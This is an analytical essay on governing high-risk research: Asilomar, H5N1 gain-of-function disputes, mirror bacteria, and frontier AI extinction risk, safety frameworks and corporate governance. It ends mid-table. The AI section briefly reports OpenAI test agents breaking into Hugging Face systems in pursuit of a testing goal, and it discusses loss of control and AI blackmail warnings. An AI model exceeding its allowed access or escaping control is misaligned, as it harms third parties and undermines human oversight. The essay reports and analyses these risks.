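Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave a lecture in Sicily about joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes Berg recalling that about eighty people drank beer until midnight and argued about the hazards.

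In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics that their species did not already resist. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. People feared untreatable infections, or bacteria that spread cancer. *Trust in Science* explains that the scientists worried mainly because they could not predict how the new combinations would behave.

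The pause lasted until a meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 24–27 February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised it. The participants adopted two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and they should match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The participants also defined four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* calls the meeting's most significant outcome. For riskier work, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought nobody should attempt the most dangerous experiments yet.

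In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. It began to relax them within three years. By then researchers had tested some of the fears by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and had found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain could not cause an epidemic, and many laboratories had used recombinant DNA without any known harm. Companies that hoped to sell insulin made by bacteria also wanted looser rules, but the evidence supported most of the changes. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a version that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

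Most of the people at Asilomar were molecular biologists. Lawyers, physicians and journalists also attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians and cleaners, or the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that Americans had been debating human genetic engineering for years. Leaving out weapons proved the more serious omission. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, but the Soviet Union, a party to the treaty, went on to use genetic engineering in a large secret weapons programme.

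In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of ordinary residents to review them. After months of hearings, the board let the work proceed with extra safeguards. It added that the value of knowledge cannot justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk. Its technical conclusions were close to those of the National Institutes of Health, but residents who would bear the risk had taken part in the decision.

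### Making bird flu more contagious

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the researchers wanted to find genetic warning signs that health agencies could look for in wild viruses. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

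An American advisory board asked both teams to remove the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It dropped this request after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in 2012. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had meanwhile agreed to stop such work for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how they extended the pause and then ended it themselves after a year.

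Some epidemiologists thought the researchers should not be the ones to decide. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules drawn up after the Second World War for medical experiments. They argued that an experiment may endanger lives only if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and nobody can get those benefits more safely. The Code protects people who take part in experiments, but the reasons for such a rule apply at least as strongly to a pandemic, which would reach billions of people who never agreed to take part.

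### From a laboratory accident to expected deaths

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the risk by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection, the chance that it would spread worldwide, and the number of people it would then kill.

For the first factor, they used reports from American laboratories working with pathogens on a government list of dangerous ones. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four, had reported four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For the second factor, a simulation put the chance that an infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at 10 to 20%, and simpler models gave 5 to 60%. The number of deaths depends on how many people catch the virus and how many of those die. Past flu pandemics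 had infected 24 to 38% of the world's population. The death rate of a new strain was unknown, so they used a range from 1% to the 60% seen in known H5N1 cases.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| *Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year* | *0.01%* | *0.12%* |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
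| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| *Deaths in a pandemic* | *17 million* | *1.6 billion* |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | **1,700** | **1.9 million** |

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded the expected deaths to between 2,000 and 1.4 million. They gave the lowest pandemic death toll as 2 million but probably meant 20 million, since only the larger number gives 2,000 expected deaths. A second set of accident records, from a federal research institute, showed about one infection per 100 years of full-time work. From these records, they calculated between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per worker per year.

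The top of the range is the least believable part. The 60% death rate counts only confirmed infections, and including undetected mild cases would lower it, as it did for COVID-19. Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed out that a virus spreading between ferrets might not spread between people, and that a strain adapted to people might kill fewer than 1% of them. But the estimate could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at other biosafety levels while the four infections came only from level 3, and because laboratories in some other countries follow looser standards.

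Even the low estimate, 1,700 expected deaths from one laboratory-year, is about 14 times the figure that led Kent to object to the RHIC collider, which was an upper limit of 120 expected deaths over a ten-year experiment. A flu pandemic would not threaten human survival in the way a strangelet might, but flu pandemics have already happened.

### Fouchier's reply

At a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said he preferred no numbers to ridiculous ones. A month later, in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015), he published his own estimate, which was many orders of magnitude smaller than the ones he had criticized.

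Fouchier objected to judging his laboratory by the average record of others. His team worked in pairs, wore protective clothing and masks, and handled the virus only inside sealed cabinets and isolators. They had also been vaccinated against H5N1. The American accident reports for 2004 to 2010 contained no accidental infections with a virus. Fouchier accepted that these reports had limitations but thought they probably reflected good modern practice.

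In their *Reply* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015), his critics argued that even if no viral infection occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3/2,044, or about 0.15% a year. That is slightly below the 0.2% they had originally used, and the limit should be higher because not all of those laboratories worked with viruses. They added that level 3 and level 4 laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan had all had accidental infections, and that laboratories usually fail to report such accidents.

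The absence of viral infections therefore explains hardly any of the difference between the two estimates. The amount of protection the safeguards provide matters far more. If four safeguards each prevent nine out of ten disasters that would otherwise occur, and they fail independently, together they make a pandemic 10,000 times less likely. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure would fall from one in 10,000 a year to one in 100 million. But safeguards often fail together, like the flooded generators at Fukushima. For example, quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing that a worker has been exposed.

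Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory should be safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed most of the same safeguards as reasons their figure might be too high. But his estimate also has to allow for argument error. If there is a 1% chance that the safeguards do not work as described, and the risk is then back to one in 10,000 a year, this alone puts the annual risk of a pandemic at one in a million. Using the low death toll, that is 17 expected deaths a year, which is a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate but still far more than the result of multiplying together the effects of a long list of safeguards.

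### Why the benefits resisted measurement

The American government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits of research that alters dangerous viruses, and the study appeared in 2016. There were too few reliable records of laboratory accidents to estimate absolute probabilities, so the firm mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It found that only a small part of the research could add much to the danger from natural strains. The firm described the benefits but did not quantify them, so they could not be compared numerically with expected deaths.

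Supporters expected the flu experiments to improve surveillance by showing which wild viruses were becoming dangerous. But nobody had identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so there was no way to check whether the experiments improved prediction. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that the same mutation can have different effects in different viruses. They also saw no sign that the H5N1 experiments had influenced pandemic preparations, since some governments had been stockpiling vaccines before the experiments.

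They proposed comparing the experiments with other uses of the money. If the experiments would save 1,000 lives and spending the same amount on vaccines would save 900, only the extra 100 lives count in favour of the experiments. They acknowledged that the experiments might lead to unexpected discoveries, but so might the research that would replace them. *Gain-of-Function Research* sets out the resulting rule that an experiment's added benefit over safer methods must exceed its added risk.

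The best argument for the experiments is that they might help reduce the large number of deaths from natural pandemics. The flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 killed at least 50 million people, an average of about 400,000 a year since 1900. Research that reduced these deaths by 0.5 per cent would save 2,000 lives a year, slightly more than the 1,700 expected deaths at the low end of the table. Nobody has shown that these experiments could achieve that when safer research could not, but the comparison explains why well-informed people who wanted to prevent pandemics could disagree about them.

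### American policy since 2014

In the summer of 2014, the US government disclosed that its laboratories had mishandled anthrax, shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, it stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause covered up to 18 NIH projects.

The US pause on funding for some experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up a review of such experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the review covered attempts to make a pathogen more contagious or more harmful if the result was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*,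 Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the department to publish its reviews before the experiments began, so that outsiders could see its reasoning.

COVID-19 made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Its origin is still disputed. On 5 May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. He gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

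The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that could seriously harm society if it aims at any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. These outcomes include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that might fall under this ban needs a recommendation from a new independent review body. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit ban on such research.

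A ban avoids the argument over accident rates, but officials still have to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm it might do, according to a footnote in the policy. The policy gives no probability at which harm becomes unacceptable. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as banning everything on the list. The ban is slightly narrower than that, because an experiment must also threaten serious harm to society. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a concern that restricting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

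The policy meets some of the critics' demands for independence. Members of the review body must have no conflicts of interest, the government must name them, and they must report their recommendations publicly every year. But scientists first classify their own research. The reviewers may check up to a quarter of the cases where scientists declare that the rules do not apply, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration. Privately funded research remains legal, and according to the policy, stopping it would require a new law.

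Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place, so even research that the new policy would allow may have to wait.

### Renouncing mirror bacteria in advance

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December, 38 scientists warned that nobody should make one without convincing evidence that it would be safe. Inglesby was one of them, and some of the others had spent years working towards the technology. Two members of the group later wrote in Think Global Health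 that making a mirror bacterium might become possible within 10 to 30 years.

The immune system recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so it might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that such a bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use but might still thrive if it were robust enough. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and there might be no way to remove it from the environment.

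One argument for giving up work on mirror bacteria now is that little would be lost. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and these molecules could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a mirror bacterium would kill everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, and most of the benefits are available without taking that risk. No company depends on mirror bacteria yet, and few careers do, so a ban would meet less resistance now than in twenty years.

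Waiting for better evidence would also be riskier than it was after Asilomar. Researchers in the 1970s could test weakened bacteria under containment and relax the rules when the results were reassuring. Testing a mirror bacterium this way would require creating one first, and John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, says in HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* that no biological containment is absolute.

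Sceptics can fairly object that nobody has ever observed a mirror bacterium. British government advisers say its reversed molecules might help it escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Claims that it would certainly destroy all life go well beyond the evidence. Still, the fear is based on something biologists have long known, that immune cells and enzymes depend on molecular shape. Biologists can also test an important part of the argument at little risk by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, without building a mirror cell.

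Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and an ethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers said that self-reproducing mirror cells might be catastrophic. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent the creation of mirror life worldwide, and another international meeting followed in Singapore on 28 September. These bodies can only advise, but the American policy of July 2026 includes the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban. The policy does not cover privately funded research or most research done entirely on computers, and a ban in one country would not stop a laboratory in another.

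Most people calling for a ban would still allow work on mirror molecules, so governments would have to decide which steps towards a living cell to forbid. For example, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also make it easier to create a mirror bacterium.

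## Frontier AI: private decisions about a disputed risk

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They train these systems on vast amounts of text and other data, then reward them for doing tasks well. Nobody programs the systems' behaviour line by line, so the companies have to test them to learn what they can do and what they tend to do. The companies increasingly sell them as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

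Some AI developers think a later system might kill everyone, and some keep working even though they put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The physicists at Los Alamos, by contrast, went ahead with the first nuclear test after convincing themselves that it would not ignite the atmosphere. AI companies decide for themselves whether to continue, mostly under rules they wrote.

### The dispute of September 2026

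On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes posts in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that comes to far surpass people by doing the research that produces its own successors.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also thought the risk from current models was low, according to FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

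His colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports his view that current methods only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He described the industry's tentative plan as building AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems.

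Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected earlier estimates by prominent people in the field.

| Person | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Elon Musk, head of a rival AI company | up to 20% | the same |
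| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |

These figures are hard to compare because only Hubinger gave a deadline, and Amodei's wording could include disasters that most people survive. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave a conditional warning instead. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

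A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. Spread over ten years, the risk is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the level British nuclear regulators call intolerable for the public.

IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that in August Anthropic had officially described the risk that its models would start a catastrophe as low, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Hubinger did not contradict this, because he was worried about systems that nobody has built yet. But a company that reviews its models one at a time can find each one acceptable without ever deciding whether to accept a 10% chance of extinction from the whole programme.

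### Why they continue

Marks said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Governments reason similarly. TheWrap quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

The argument that a careful company should join the race can be sound. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and its careless rival a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But competition may also make both companies hurry. If hurrying raises each company's risk by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The company's own staff are poorly placed to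 judge whether joining raised the risk, because to say that it did, they would have to conclude that their work does harm.

Coxon decided that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic agrees that the industry should slow down together but will not slow down alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

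### Whether the percentages are guesswork

The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says the estimates are guesses that look mathematical because they are expressed as percentages. That is a fair description of where the estimates come from. Nobody has a record of superintelligent systems from which to count failures, a theory that implies a figure such as 10%, or an upper bound on the risk like the ones physicists derived for colliders.

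But a risk that nobody can quantify may still be large. A sceptic might be 99% sure that the fear is groundless and give Hubinger's figure the remaining 1%. The sceptic's own estimate would then be 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000 over the decade, which means 8 million expected deaths. The yearly risk would be one in 10,000, exactly the British regulators' limit for an intolerable risk. To reach the level they call broadly acceptable, one in a million a year, the sceptic would have to be 99.99% sure, and that confidence would also be guesswork.

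As with the colliders, such arithmetic deserves weight only if the mechanism has some independent support. Parts of the mechanism have that support. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in pursuit of a testing goal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research. Only argument supports the later steps, from a system escaping control to everyone dying.

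Benthall (2026) criticizes those later steps in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and the vulnerability of what is exposed to it. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists. If it is possible, people would probably design it eventually without AI. Benthall therefore wonders why people are alarmed about AI and not about the neglect of public health or nuclear disarmament.

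He is right that experts on AI have no special knowledge of how a virus would spread, and that better public health would help no matter who designed it. But it also matters when the virus appears, because in twenty years there may be vaccines and detectors that nobody has yet. A tool that makes such a virus easier to design also increases the number of people who might try. Benthall is less dismissive of the risk from AI that seeks power for itself. He thinks researchers should study how well societies resist domination, what such systems cost to run, and whether people could sabotage their supplies of energy and parts.

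Other sceptics question the people who give the estimates. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz quote Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who says that many of the people giving estimates believed in the danger before the technology showed its power and have fitted events to that story ever since. This doesn't settle whether they are right, but ten similar estimates from people who learned from one another are much weaker evidence than ten independent estimates.

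Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messages were marketing ahead of the companies' share sales. Big Technology finds this implausible because the warnings have prompted calls for pauses that would hurt the companies' revenue.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people fear new risks and tolerate familiar ones, as when they worry more about planes than cars. AI has the features that made people dread nuclear power, since they feel they neither understand nor control AI. But there are long records of deaths in planes and cars, and none for superintelligence. Experts were also much calmer than the public in the surveys about nuclear power, whereas some AI experts are among the most frightened and say they do not know how to control what they hope to build.

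Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* usefully points out that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It holds up the Los Alamos calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere as a model of discipline. But the physicists were looking for evidence that it would not. Applied to AI, their example would put the burden of proof on the companies that want to go ahead, and nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation.

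### A mathematician changes his arguments

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he had always worried more about climate change. He then joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

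The multiplication is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. It doesn't show that mathematicians can achieve such a reduction, which is as hard to estimate as the original risk.

Gowers is more useful on how the debate goes wrong. He describes it as having layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and further replies above those. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 his main one was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us.

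The usual reply is that a chess program has no feelings about winning but still takes its opponent's queen. To pursue a goal, a system needs only to choose actions that bring it about. A sceptic can answer that a chess program pursues its goal inside a game, and that a system that pursues a narrow goal in a test may have no lasting aims in the world. But a system could do great damage while pursuing a temporary goal, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests on a small scale. Gowers did not claim to have reached the top layer, and wrote that he was far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

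### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most of the public argument about AI risk concerns a sudden disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this risk "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. In her accumulative scenario, AI makes manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance more common, people lose trust in what they read and in one another, and economic power becomes more concentrated. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

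Suppose that a major shock has a 5% chance of happening each year, and that a society in good order has a one-in-1,000 chance of never recovering from it. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then one in 20,000. If years of smaller harms raise the chance of not recovering to one in 20, the yearly risk becomes one in 400, which is fifty times higher even though shocks are no more common.

People can also lose control gradually, without a collapse. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told the L.A. Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people hand over more and more power to AI as it automates the economy, including decisions about whom to kill in a war. Each transfer may be sensible on its own, because the AI is cheaper or better at the task.

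Dread is a poor guide to gradual danger, because a slow loss of trust or control does not feel like a catastrophe. Sceptics have trouble ruling out a sudden catastrophe, because the lack of one so far is hardly any evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Sceptics who prefer to discuss present harms do notice the individual harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they can miss the combined effect if they judge each harm separately and find that society can survive it.

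Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also has a gap, because it does not explain why societies could not recover this time, when they have often recovered from corruption, propaganda and economic collapse. An AI-run surveillance state might prevent recovery by leaving no opposition able to organise, but widespread fraud and unemployment, however serious, would not be enough.

### Limits on capability instead of risk

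*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) describes the main kinds of limits that AI companies can set. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack with over 1,000 deaths. A capability threshold limits what a model can do before it needs certain safeguards. The company might require those safeguards before releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

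Testers can check a capability directly, whereas an estimate of risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well the police would stop them. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. But they wanted companies to choose the acceptable level of risk first and use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous.

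AI companies adopted capability thresholds but mostly did not decide how much risk to accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned AI because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

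A limit on risk has to specify a probability as well as a severity. Any useful technology has some tiny probability of contributing to 100 deaths, so a company has to decide what probability it will accept, even if it never writes the answer down. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies each set their own limits and apply them differently. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards and continue.

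### The European criteria

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must write down criteria for accepting a serious risk and apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that fail or that users get around.

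Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it helps novices complete 30% of the steps in making a weapon, and novices using it complete 24% in a test. With no safety margin, the model passes. If users later find better ways to question the model and their success rate rises by a quarter, that rate reaches 30% even though the model hasn't changed. A company that expects such improvements should set its practical limit well below 24%. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out this margin.

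Under the code, a company may express its risk estimates either as ranges of probability and damage or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The company also chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable. A regulator can ask for its reasons, but two companies with the same evidence can still accept very different risks.

There is also no agreed method for adding different risks together. A model that falls just below the limit for each of biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control might still pose too much risk in total. Some companies now prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case makes assumptions easier to check, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out hazards nobody has thought of and may give false reassurance. For the collider, the chance of an error in the safety argument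 mattered more than the calculated risk, and AI developers have much weaker theory to rely on than the physicists did.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

Some frameworks measure a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Anthropic's 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed a dangerous capability without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI had a similar clause. Meta committed to stopping development only if its model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on its list.

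If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a poison, a company prevents little harm by withholding another that explains it equally well. A rule that ignored this would impose large burdens for almost no gain in safety.

But small additions accumulate. Suppose society would tolerate a yearly risk of one in 1,000, and twenty companies, one after another, release models that each add one in 10,000 to the risk from those already available. Each company can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have created a risk of two in 1,000, twice the limit. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next company compares its own model. To prevent this, someone has to limit the total risk.

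### What the frameworks are worth

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria cannot fully explain the low scores.

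The marks should be read with some caution because all six researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the standard they used. They also graded what companies wrote, so a company that published promises would score well even if it broke them, while one that managed its risks well but published little would score badly.

xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Only four companies scored at least 50% for their commitment to halt development when safeguards prove inadequate, and eight scored 25% or less. The median score was 6% for processes to show that a system will not escape control, the danger Hubinger was worried about. No company promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

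Vague promises are also legally safer. California requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to prove that it broke its promise. The law may discourage the precise commitments that would make it useful, unless it also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

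Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they had graded. According to Semafor, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new framework it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

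### Who can overrule a safety decision

Most of the twelve frameworks did not make clear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Seven companies did not mention internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. These gaps are especially serious for models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that rules for this use may be largely absent. If AI begins to improve itself, it will probably start inside these laboratories, before any release that a framework might stop.

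Anthropic has gone further than most companies in limiting the power of ordinary shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares carry no claim on profits, elects most of the directors. According to thezvi's reading of the October filing, however, the founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust gains control only after enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

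This arrangement could protect a cautious decision from investors who want faster growth, but it also leaves the founders free to make a reckless one. Outsiders have to trust the founders' judgement either way. Independent review matters most when the people in charge have reasons to want a particular answer, as the founders of a company worth more than a trillion dollars do.

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warns that flaws in one model might pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that models could develop too fast for the company to evaluate them. The company also acknowledges concern about such risks "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic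 IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

Companies list even remote dangers in these documents, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than its staff's statements are. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes warnings that safety failures "could adversely affect our business".

### How much risk economic growth could justify

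The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, close to what Hubinger's estimate implies. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk, and keep the wealth it has gained.

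Let c₀ be consumption at the start, g the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and u(c) how good life is at consumption c, with extinction counting as zero. If society uses AI for T years, its expected wellbeing is

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is how good life will be for the survivors. Using AI a little longer raises consumption but puts everything at risk again. The best time to stop is when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

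u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

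How quickly that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Wellbeing from each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same as from the last doubling | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | a quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

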